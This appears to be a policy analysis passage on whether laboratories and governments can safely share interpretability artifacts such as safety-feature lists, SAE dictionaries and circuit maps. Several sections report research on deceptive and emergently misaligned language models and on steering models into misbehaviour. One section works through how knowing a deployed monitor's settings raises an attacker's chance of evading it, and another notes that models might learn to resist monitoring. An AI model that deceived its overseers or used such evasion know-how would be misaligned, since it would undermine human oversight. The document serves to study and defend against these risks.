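Anthropic's researchers made an early list of safety-related features in 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model's dictionary had far too many features to read through, so they gave it several prompts on one subject, such as AIs that pretend to be good, and kept the features that were active on all of them but not on prompts without that subject. They also examined features whose directions were close to one they had already found, and features that had contributed most to a particular answer. They grouped the features into unsafe code, bias, flattery, deception and power-seeking, and dangerous or criminal content.

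Researchers tested the labels by forcing some features far above their normal values. When they set a feature for secrecy to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user in its notes before answering. When they raised a feature for unsafe code, Claude wrote a program with a security hole.

Even so, the researchers cautioned that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety. A model trained on many stories about traitors will have features for treachery whether or not it ever betrays anyone. The feature for "treacherous turns" also activated on a complaint about companies that add advertisements once they dominate a market.

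*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, started from a behaviour instead of a subject. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on narrow sets of bad answers, such as wrong advice about car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

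The team compared the activations of an SAE's 2.1 million features before and after the extra training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most. It then steered the model with each of these and narrowed the list to the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained copies. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, which few people would have listed as a danger in advance.

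The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This is good evidence that a safety feature can reveal what ordinary tests miss, but Wang and colleagues admit that the case was fairly easy. They already knew which behaviour they were looking for, and the extra training was brief, so the feature was likely to stand out.

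Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. For each model, they used the labels to pick about 30 relevant-looking features from those that had changed most. A fifth of these caused misalignment when the team steered with them, whereas features picked at random from the same pool almost never did. The labels therefore helped the team find features that cause misalignment.

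### A Chinese taxonomy

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compiled a much longer list in *Safe-SAIL*. The team, led from Alibaba, labelled 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B, one of the company's small open-weight models.

The researchers collected queries on each subject and had a language model rewrite every query to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. A useful feature is active on the originals but not on the rewritten versions. Suppose a feature is active on 40 of 100 originals and 5 of the rewritten versions. Its precision is 0.89, because 40 of the 45 queries that activate it are about the subject, and its recall is 0.40, because it is active on 40 of the 100 originals. The team kept features that passed a threshold for both precision and recall.

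As in SAEBench, a language model then used each label to predict where the feature would be active. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the three labelling models. Predictions from its labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.29 for the American model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team steered only some of the features and describes its evidence that they influence behaviour as preliminary.

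Weng and colleagues withheld the SAEs' training data and the raw harmful text, but released the SAEs, the labels and software for exploring them. Alibaba would therefore gain little from an American laboratory's method for making such a list.

### Deception at four levels of detail

How much a taxonomy reveals depends on what each entry includes. An entry for deception could include only the category's name, or it could add labelled examples, the directions for deception in one model, or the settings of a monitor in use.

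A broad feature name such as "deception" reveals almost nothing. Anthropic's system cards already disclose that the company looks for deception, and the word is of no use to an attacker. A narrower name, such as "hiding skill at chemistry from testers", can hint at an ability that the laboratory has not announced.

Labelled examples are more useful to both a rival and an attacker. A rival can use them to train a probe on its own model, and an attacker can learn from them what kind of wording activates the feature and perhaps what doesn't. For instance, Weng and colleagues describe harmful requests in Hindi that their model failed to refuse, where the features for the relevant concepts were weak or inactive. This helps developers who want to fix the fault as well as anyone who wants to exploit it.

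However, the labels may not describe what the features do. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested 38 models in a game they could win by lying about their faction, and all of them lied. The researchers examined features in Gemma and Llama models. Features with machine-written labels about deception were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying. An attacker who avoided activating these features would gain little, because monitoring them would seldom have caught the lies anyway.

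More dangerously, a rival that checked its model for the listed features and found none active might conclude that the model was honest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns against this inference, because features with harmless-looking labels can also contribute to deception. There is some support for this in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which describes a jailbreak defence that deliberately ignored labels when choosing features for steering. Its top two choices in Llama-3.1-8B would not have been obvious entries in a safety taxonomy. The first was often active on text about free speech and freedom of assembly, and the second had no discernible pattern.

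With a feature's direction, anyone who has the model's parameters can measure how strongly any text activates that feature, without the developer noticing, and can steer the model. In experiments by Vetter and colleagues, steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. Steering away from a feature in Gemma 2 9B cut misalignment from 17–28% to about 1%. People have also used findings about refusal to remove safeguards from open-weight models. But *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) used safety-related directions to make Gemma 2 9B safer, reaching a safety rate of up to 99.6% while changing 0.19% of its parameters.

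For an open-weight model, a rival could probably find these directions without help. Another team had already reported three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues could use to cause misalignment, although the two teams selected features differently. A rival may not even need a misbehaving model to study, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned copy existed. Directions from a secret model are different because nobody outside the laboratory could have found them, but a rival can't use them to steer that model without its parameters.

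A deployed monitor's settings include the layer it reads, the features or probe weights it uses, and the score that triggers an alarm. Developers have begun to build such monitors for their products. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes can detect high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. These settings fit only one model, so they do little for a rival's own safety work, but they may greatly help an attacker, even one who can only use the model through a chat window.

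Suppose one rewording in ten gets a harmful request past a monitor, and the company closes an account after three alarms. Someone who knows nothing about the monitor has a chance of $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, of getting through before the account closes. If knowing the monitor's settings raises the success rate of each attempt to one in two, that chance rises to $1 - 0.5^3$, or 88%. These numbers are invented, but a person wouldn't need the model's parameters to gain this advantage.

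A taxonomy may also have little to do with the monitor that protects a model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with ordinary activations for detecting deception in Gemma 2 27B and found that SAE features gave no clear improvement, except for some probes where the lies involved pressure to cause harm. A developer might therefore use a probe on the ordinary activations. Someone with the full list of deception features would then still not know what the monitor measured.

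### The case for openness

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the danger as part of a dual-use problem. If developers monitor a model using publicly known features, attackers can construct inputs that do not activate them. Methods for correcting a model's factual knowledge can also insert falsehoods. *SAFER* (2025), for example, identifies safety-related features in a reward model, which scores answers during training, and uses them to show how to poison the training data and how to clean it.

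The survey argues that this doesn't justify restricting the research, because advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. *The Secret Agenda* supports this argument. Because Google and Goodfire had published their SAEs, its researchers could show that deception labels were unreliable. Attackers also seem not to need a list. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, many of the features the defence selected were less active under jailbreaks, which suggests that existing jailbreaks often suppress such features even though their writers may never have heard of them.

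But a confidential exchange between two governments would provide much less outside scrutiny than publication does. The reply also defends research in general, so it does not settle whether a company should disclose the settings of a live monitor. The survey's practical advice is more helpful here, as it suggests that developers test their systems against attackers who know the safeguards fully, and that outside researchers work with a developer to fix a failure before publishing the details. Disclosing a monitor's settings would do limited damage if the monitor still works in such a test. If it fails, its protection depends on secrecy, and a leak from an employee would do as much harm as an exchange with Beijing.

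There is little evidence on how well deception monitors would work against an attacker who knows their settings. *Rift* (2026) describes a small experiment in which lies by two open-weight models, Qwen-7B and Phi-3, were just as detectable when the models were told to hide them. But the models were told only to act naturally and avoid suspicion, which is much easier for a detector to handle than an attacker with that knowledge.

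The model itself might also learn to evade a monitor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the possibility that sufficiently capable models could learn from published interpretability methods to represent information in ways that resist analysis. A private exchange carries less of this risk than publication, as long as both governments keep the material out of training data.

### Would common categories help diplomats?

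No study appears to have examined whether a shared vocabulary for these categories would help the United States and China, but it might. The channel the two governments have announced for AI incidents will work poorly if a message such as "our model deceived its testers" means different things in Washington and Beijing. Agreeing on terms would not require either side to disclose anything about its models.

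Researchers do not yet use such terms consistently. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They did not count answers that only expressed a desire for more power. Vetter and colleagues had another model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. Both teams studied emergent misalignment, but a 20% rate in one paper is not equivalent to a 20% rate in the other.

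The American and Chinese lists differ even more. Anthropic's groups and Alibaba's overlap mainly on violence and other dangerous content. Anthropic had no group for politics, and Alibaba had none for deception. However, Weng and colleagues name deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, as a possible extension. American officials would probably refuse to help refine a list of political features, because the Chinese authorities could use it for censorship. Negotiators could easily leave that category out, and negotiating over the others could at least show each side what the other considers dangerous.

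Defining the terms by behaviour would be better than defining them by features. Two laboratories could each report a "deception" feature even though one feature responds to lies and the other to spy novels. A definition such as "the model asserts something false when its other answers show that it has the correct information", with a few examples written for the purpose, would let both sides test their own models for the same behaviour.

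### What to share at each level

Governments can share category names by default, once someone has checked that none of them hints at an unannounced ability. They can usually share labelled examples too, if the passages come from public text or the laboratory wrote them for the exchange, and if the labels come with evidence of how well they predict the feature's activity. Examples of harmful requests that a deployed model fails to catch should go to the model's developer first.

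Whether a laboratory should share directions depends on whether the model's weights are public. It can share most directions from an open-weight model, because a rival could find them itself, but it should review any new one that is unusually effective at weakening safeguards. It should withhold directions from a model whose weights are secret, because they would do little for the rival's own safety work and would become dangerous if the weights leaked.

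Laboratories can usually share the method for building a monitor, but they should not share the settings of one in use, even when the model is open-weight.

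## How much do dictionaries and circuit maps of frontier models reveal?

A list of safety-related features covers a small part of a model's full dictionary, which also has features for bridges, tax law, protein chemistry and everything else the SAE has found. Circuit maps describe how such features work together to produce an answer. When a model's parameters are secret, only its developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can make a dictionary or a circuit map of it.

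### Two dictionaries from 2024

In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and each SAE reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million working features. In the smallest, about 2% stayed inactive.

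Some features were surprisingly general. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs as well as text, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. But Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model computes.

Anthropic published the passages that activated many of the features, but not the features' directions. It keeps details of the model secret for safety and competitive reasons, so the paper also omits the model's size, uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and leaves the units off some graphs.

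Units on a graph may sound harmless, but they can disclose the width of a layer. An SAE with $K$ features for a layer of width $D$ has about $2KD$ parameters, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. On $N$ tokens, the total computation $C$ is therefore about $12KDN$. Anyone who can read $C$, $K$ and $N$ off a graph can work out

$$D \approx \frac{C}{12KN}$$

In an invented example, an SAE with 1,048,576 features needs $1.03 \times 10^{20}$ operations for a billion tokens. The formula gives a width of about 8,190, and most engineers would guess 8,192 because it is a power of two.

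In June 2024, OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features that it had made for GPT-4. It let the public browse some of these features, but released complete SAEs only for GPT-2, a much older model whose parameters were already public. OpenAI reported that replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model perform like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Even a rival with the whole dictionary would therefore have had a very incomplete description of GPT-4.

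### The parts of a dictionary

A dictionary consists of a shape, labels, example texts and directions, and a laboratory can share some of these without the others.

The shape of a dictionary file reveals the model's width, which is the length of its activation lists. In the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B, each list has 3,584 numbers, so a dictionary with 16,384 features needs 16,384 × 3,584, or about 58.7 million, numbers for its directions. With a secret model, a rival would divide the count of numbers in the file by the number of features to get the width.

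The width is only a rough guide to the model's size. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of parameters in a transformer as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. For Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, this gives 6.5 billion, but the real figure is about 9 billion. The rule can be much less accurate for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The width may not stay secret, since researchers worked it out for several OpenAI models in 2024 through the company's public interface.

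A rival can read a dictionary's feature labels immediately, and the labels may disclose something about the training data. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally need a larger dictionary to get their own features. If a fairly small dictionary had separate features for dozens of obscure enzymes, a reader might suspect that the developer had trained the model on a lot of biochemistry. Labels may also hint at capabilities, but a model can represent a subject without being good at it.

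Example texts don't have to expose any training data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took theirs from open datasets when they studied a later Claude model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

### Directions without the model

Directions make up almost all the numbers in a dictionary, and there is a good argument that they are nearly useless to a rival. A direction is a set of coordinates in one model's activations. A rival without the model cannot compute those activations, so it has nothing to apply the direction to.

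The toy layer that read the French lease illustrates this. Its features were French text (1, 0), computer code (−1, 0), sport (0, 1) and contract law (0, −1), and the lease produced the activations (3, −2). Suppose a Chinese laboratory has this dictionary but not the model. It runs the lease through its own model, which has learned the same concepts but happens to store them along different axes, and gets (−2, 3). With the American encoder, it then computes

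$$z = (0,\ 1.9,\ 2.9,\ 0)$$

The lease now appears to be about sport and, to a lesser extent, computer code. Real layers have thousands of axes, and the two models' layers would probably have different widths.

The angles between the directions don't depend on the axes, and anyone can measure them. In the toy layer, French and computer code point in opposite directions. Together with the labels, the angles show which concepts are related in the model. This is scientifically interesting, though it is hard to see how a developer would use it to build a better model. The argument would be weaker if researchers could reliably translate directions from one model to another.

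It also holds only while the parameters stay secret. A thief who had them could run the model, compute its activations and immediately use every direction in the dictionary, including those for safety features. The dictionary would spare the thief from training an SAE, but this would mainly save time, because anyone able to steal and run a frontier model could probably afford to train one or manage with cheaper tools such as probes.

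A government that hands over a dictionary cannot know whether the model's parameters will leak later. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, an invented figure, the chance over five years would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. By then the model might be too old to be worth attacking, but the dictionary might also work on newer versions derived from it. OpenAI's researchers were able to use one SAE to compare GPT-4o before and after extra training on bad advice.

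Once a laboratory publishes a model's parameters, the dictionary's shape discloses nothing more, and outside researchers can use the dictionary to inspect the model, as they do with Gemma Scope. A laboratory that plans to publish the parameters could therefore wait and release the dictionary on the same day.

### How a circuit map describes a procedure

A circuit map, unlike a direction, makes sense to someone who has never had access to the model. Its boxes are labeled and its arrows show the order of the steps, so another developer could try to train a model to follow the same procedure, or build the procedure into an architecture.

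Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how Anthropic makes such maps, and Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they kept the model's attention pattern fixed and added corrections for whatever the transcoder missed. The strength of the arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

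$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the second. Researchers have to calculate that connection through the original model, so a rival with only the finished maps could not draw new ones. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if this passes a threshold.

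Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of features by a factor of ten, which loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. This still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

One of these diagrams shows how Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to output the name of a capital city. Both paths lead to features that make the model output "Austin". A shortcut also leads to the answer without passing through Texas.

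Suppose, using invented numbers, that the features for saying "Austin" need more than 4 units of input to become active. They get 3 from the Texas features, 2 from the features for naming a capital and 1 directly from the Dallas features. The total is 6, so the model says "Austin". If researchers suppress the Dallas features, the Texas input and the direct Dallas input both disappear. The remaining 2 units come from the features for naming a capital, which stay active. If researchers suppress those features instead, 4 units remain, which is not enough. If they replace Texas with California, "Austin" gets only 3 units while "Sacramento" gets 5.

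The real experiments gave the same results. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that push it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They had labeled and grouped the features before running these tests, which makes it less likely that they fitted their explanation to the results.

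In another example, Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but changing them at other points had no effect. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

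These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even the successful maps show only a small fraction of what the model does. They show what information attention moves between tokens, but not why. A map may also skip a step that the model takes, because a transcoder's features can act directly on much later layers. A competitor who tried to rebuild a procedure from one of these maps would have an incomplete plan that might be wrong in places.

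### What a competitor could do with one circuit

A competitor would gain little from the Dallas map. Its own models can probably answer such two-step questions already, and it could use public software to draw a similar map of an open-weight model. If it wanted its models to improve, it could train them on more two-step questions, which requires no map. It could also try to train for the procedure the map shows, by collecting sentences that name a city but not its state, probing whether its model represents the state a few layers later, and rewarding the model when it does. There seems to be no published evidence that this more elaborate approach works better.

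A map of a skill that the competitor's models lack could be more valuable. For example, it could show how a secret model keeps track of an unfinished plan during a week of programming, including what it stores, when it updates this and what makes it return to an earlier goal. The strengths of the arrows would be specific to that model, but the names and order of the steps would apply more widely and might suggest what training examples to write or what kind of memory to add. Current maps are far from this, since each covers the choice of a single token.

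A map could also reveal facts about the world that the model has learned and people have not. Sharkey and colleagues list extracting such knowledge among the field's goals, and ask what scientists could learn about protein folding from a model that predicts it well. A map that explained such a prediction might help a rival's chemists more than its AI developers.

### From a finding to a training method

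In July 2026, Anthropic published a finding about how its models reason and turned it directly into a training method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that represent words a model could say but may never say. They measured how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the activations after the last layer at that token and later ones. They then averaged the effect over a thousand short texts:

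$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t$$

The result is a square table with as many rows as the layer is wide. The researchers multiply a layer's activations by this table and apply the model's usual last step to get a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

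Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows the word "spider" partway through the model's processing, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

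These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues removed them, the model could barely do multi-step reasoning, though it still wrote fluently. The researchers compare the patterns to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes a small amount of information available to many specialised systems in the brain. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

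The lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its ranked lists do not show how those concepts are related. The researchers cannot make sense of some of the lists. They also warn that a harmful behavior could become so automatic that it bypasses these patterns, so a developer should not rely on the lens alone to monitor a model.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers on a scale from 0 to 100, which makes the numbers easy to read as percentages and hides how many layers the model has. Anthropic released the code and the test prompts, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models. Readers mostly see lists of words from Claude itself, and they don't need more than that to use the method. The lens requires no SAE and worked better than two older methods with as few as ten texts. *J-Space*,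 a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The researchers reasoned that if a model thinks with words it could say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it thinks. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway through each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered using principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. They then trained the model on these answers only, without showing it the excerpts from the constitution.

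The later tests never asked the model to reflect. In 27 cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on progress, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed 176 patterns for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such patterns raised it only to 0.23. The theory explains most of the improvement in the first test and a smaller share in the second.

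A rival could copy this method without any of Claude's directions or parameters. In these tests it made a model more honest, which both governments should want, but a developer could write answers based on other principles. Gurnee and colleagues also mention related research that uses a similar approach to teach models to solve problems. So this is better evidence than the Dallas map that a description of a model's reasoning can help others train their models. But the help comes from the general finding, which they can test on open-weight models.

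### A few examples or the full map

Each circuit map of Claude 3.5 Haiku covers one prompt, so there is no single map of everything the model does. The nearest equivalent would be the transcoder with all its labels and a very large collection of maps. A published map with 300 features would include one in 100,000 of the transcoder's 30 million features. A hundred such maps with no features in common would include 30,000, or 0.1% of the total.

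Who chooses the prompts matters as much as the number of maps. Anthropic chose subjects such as state capitals and rhymes. A rival would ask about network intrusion, weapons or whatever its own models do badly. A laboratory that drew maps on request would give the rival a form of access to the model, even if it shared no parameters.

Readers can also learn more from a collection of maps than from each map separately. If a feature keeps the same number in every map, they can join the maps wherever that feature appears and follow longer paths than any one map shows. A laboratory could make this harder by renumbering the features for each release, although readers might still match features by their distinctive labels.

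Even one chosen example can reveal an incidental detail about a model. In 2024, Anthropic used a simplified tokenizer in its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. A year later, Ameisen and colleagues traced how a small research model completes an acronym, and had to explain that its tokenizer uses a special token that works like a Caps Lock key. Anthropic presumably judged this harmless, and the model was not Claude. But readers needed that detail to follow the example, so a reviewer can't always remove such information without spoiling the explanation.

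The transcoder deserves stricter treatment than an ordinary SAE because the MLPs it imitates hold about two thirds of the parameters in the layers of a typical transformer. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with a transcoder, and the new version predicted the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. A rival would still need the original attention layers to run this version, but sharing a complete transcoder comes much closer to sharing part of the model than publishing a diagram about Dallas does.

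### Where the high rating rests on evidence

The clearest evidence is that dictionaries and circuit maps can reveal a model's architecture. A table of directions reveals the exact width of a layer, and a complete cross-layer transcoder would also reveal the number of layers. Anthropic left units off its graphs, which suggests that it considers such details sensitive, although companies also keep many things secret out of habit. There is less evidence that descriptions of a model's reasoning can help others train or design models. The H3 architecture and the honesty training both began with such a description, but each relied on a general finding rather than a full dictionary or map.

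No rival appears to have gained a capability from a dictionary or circuit map of a secret model, but this proves little because no laboratory seems to have released a complete one for a frontier model. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) list exposure of proprietary information among the security risks of interpretability. They also expect some developers to resist transparency to protect their intellectual property, which they think increases the risk to everyone. They cite LoBOX, a proposal to vary how much detail people see according to their role. Under such a scheme, an auditor hired by the laboratory could see a full map while a foreign government sees a few examples.

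A laboratory gives up little by being cautious with dictionaries, because a rival has hardly any use for the directions. As with safety-related features, the laboratory can withhold the directions until it publishes the model's parameters, and share a reviewed selection of labels.

Withholding every circuit map would do more harm, because a map showing how a model recognises that it is being tested could help foreign testers find the same fault in their own models. A laboratory can usually share maps of ordinary knowledge, such as the one about Dallas, after checking them for incidental details. It should withhold maps of refusals and of skills that set its model apart, along with the transcoder and any large collection of maps. If it can reproduce a safety lesson from a withheld map on an open-weight model, it can still share that lesson.

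## Do different models share representations, and does that change what is safe to share?

A rival can use the directions in a secret model's dictionary only if it can translate them to fit its own model. The dictionary's labels also reveal less if the rival's models contain much the same features. Both points depend on universality, the claim that different models learn similar features and circuits. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed its best-known form, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. They argued that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when their designs and training data differ, because they all model the same reality.

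Universality combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Two models have the same concepts. Each has a feature for the Rhône, for instance.
- They arrange their concepts in a similar geometry. In both, the Rhône lies close to other rivers and far from tax law.
- They compute with their concepts in the same way. When a user asks for the capital of the country where the Rhône rises, both go from the river to Switzerland and from there to Bern.

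Whether a dictionary's labels tell a rival anything new depends on which concepts the rival's model shares with the one studied. The rival can translate the dictionary's directions only if the two models' geometry is similar enough, and a circuit map describes the rival's model only if both models do the computation in the same way.

### How to compare the insides of two models

To look for shared concepts, researchers run the same text through both models and record how active each feature is on each token. Suppose a feature in one model scores 0, 4, 0, 2 and 0 on five tokens, and a feature in the other scores 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0. The scores rise and fall in proportion, so their correlation is 1, even though the second feature is half as strong. Researchers then pair each feature with the one it correlates with best. They can require one-to-one pairs or let several features share a partner.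 If the models split text into different tokens, researchers have to align the tokens first.

Geometry is harder to compare because two models may store the same arrangement along different axes. In the toy example, the French lease has the activations (3, −2) in the American model and (−2, 3) in the Chinese one. A French football report would have (3, 2) and (2, 3). The coordinates differ, but the two texts are 4 units apart in both models. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers list the distances between all pairs of items in each model and check how closely the two lists match. In SVCCA, they discard the directions along which each model's activations vary least, find the combinations of the remaining coordinates that correlate best between the two models, and average those correlations.

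A third measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers put one model's activations into a table $X$, with one row per text, put the other model's into a table $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other, so swapping the axes, as in the toy example, makes no difference to it.

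None of these measures can show that two models compute in the same way. To test that, researchers have to intervene on both models, for example by steering each with its version of a matched feature, and see whether the models' answers change in the same way.

### Evidence that models are alike

In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues compared SAE features in two sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, and in Google's Gemma 1 and Gemma 2. They paired the features by correlation and found more similarity than chance would produce in nearly every layer after the input, with the most in the middle layers. In *Semantic Convergence* (2025), Son, Rathore and colleagues applied the same approach to Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which differ more in size.

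They first paired features that were active on the same tokens, then tested whether the directions of these features were arranged similarly in both models. The SVCCA score was highest, at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Early layers scored about 0.35, and random pairs never averaged more than 0.034. RSA gave a similar pattern across layers but peaked at only 0.22. The two models therefore look very similar by SVCCA but only slightly similar by RSA, probably because SVCCA picks out the combinations that agree best, while RSA uses every distance between features.

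Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested geometry more directly by translating activations from one model to another. They ran the same text through a small and a large model of one family, then fitted a matrix and an offset to convert one model's activations into the other's. They could then run text through the first part of Gemma 2 2B, translate the activations, and use Gemma 2 9B to finish the prediction.

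This hybrid had a perplexity of about 27, compared with 11 for the larger model alone and 12 for the smaller one, so translation made its predictions much worse. A hybrid of two GPT-2 models did better and roughly matched the smaller of the two. Translating from large to small worked better than the reverse.

The same translation can be applied to an SAE. If $P$ and $c$ turn the rival's activations $h$ into the original model's, the rival can use the original encoder by computing

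$$z = f\big(W_e (P h + c) + b_e\big)$$

In the toy example, $P$ just swaps the two coordinates. The lease's (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2), so the American encoder correctly outputs French and contract law instead of sport and computer code.

For real models, the SAEs that Chen and colleagues transferred this way were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. Training further from the transferred SAEs still reduced the computation needed to reach a high standard by 30–50%. Simple probes transferred well on average. Steering vectors that made a model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others. All these transfers were between models of one family, trained on the same data.

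*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for the United States and China. The researchers trained a single dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. Each model kept its own encoder and decoder, but each numbered feature had to serve all four models. In about half of the training steps, the researchers selected the active features using all four models jointly, and in the rest they used one model picked at random. They also trained each model's features to reconstruct the activations of the others.

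The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation in the activations as separate SAEs did. When the 128 strongest features for a token were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four. About 17% of the labels were very clear for at least one model, and these remained fairly clear for the others, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1.

Training rewarded agreement between the models, so it produced some of this similarity. To partly address this objection, the researchers froze the dictionary and attached new models to it. Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B did about as well with the frozen dictionary as with its own SAE. American and Chinese models of this size can evidently share a dictionary of features.

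Models that share a feature don't necessarily use it in the same way. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each feature was tied to a model's input and to its output. The correlations of these scores between models were 0.52 and 0.48, which suggests that the features' roles are related but far from identical. The experiments covered only small models and English text.

### One model, two dictionaries

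The first argument against universality comes from SAEs trained on a single model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder direction and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

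By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in just one. Not all of these were junk, since one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and its label predicted its activity well.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. This may have raised the scores in studies that use those SAEs to compare Gemma models, probably including the one by Son and colleagues. The effect on that study was probably limited, because the two models' layers have different widths, so their SAEs could not have started from identical directions.

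Later studies have found that the share of features two SAEs have in common depends heavily on how researchers train them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as that one, but the two shared only 2% of their features. With 50 million tokens, the overlap was 29%. So two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well with largely different features.

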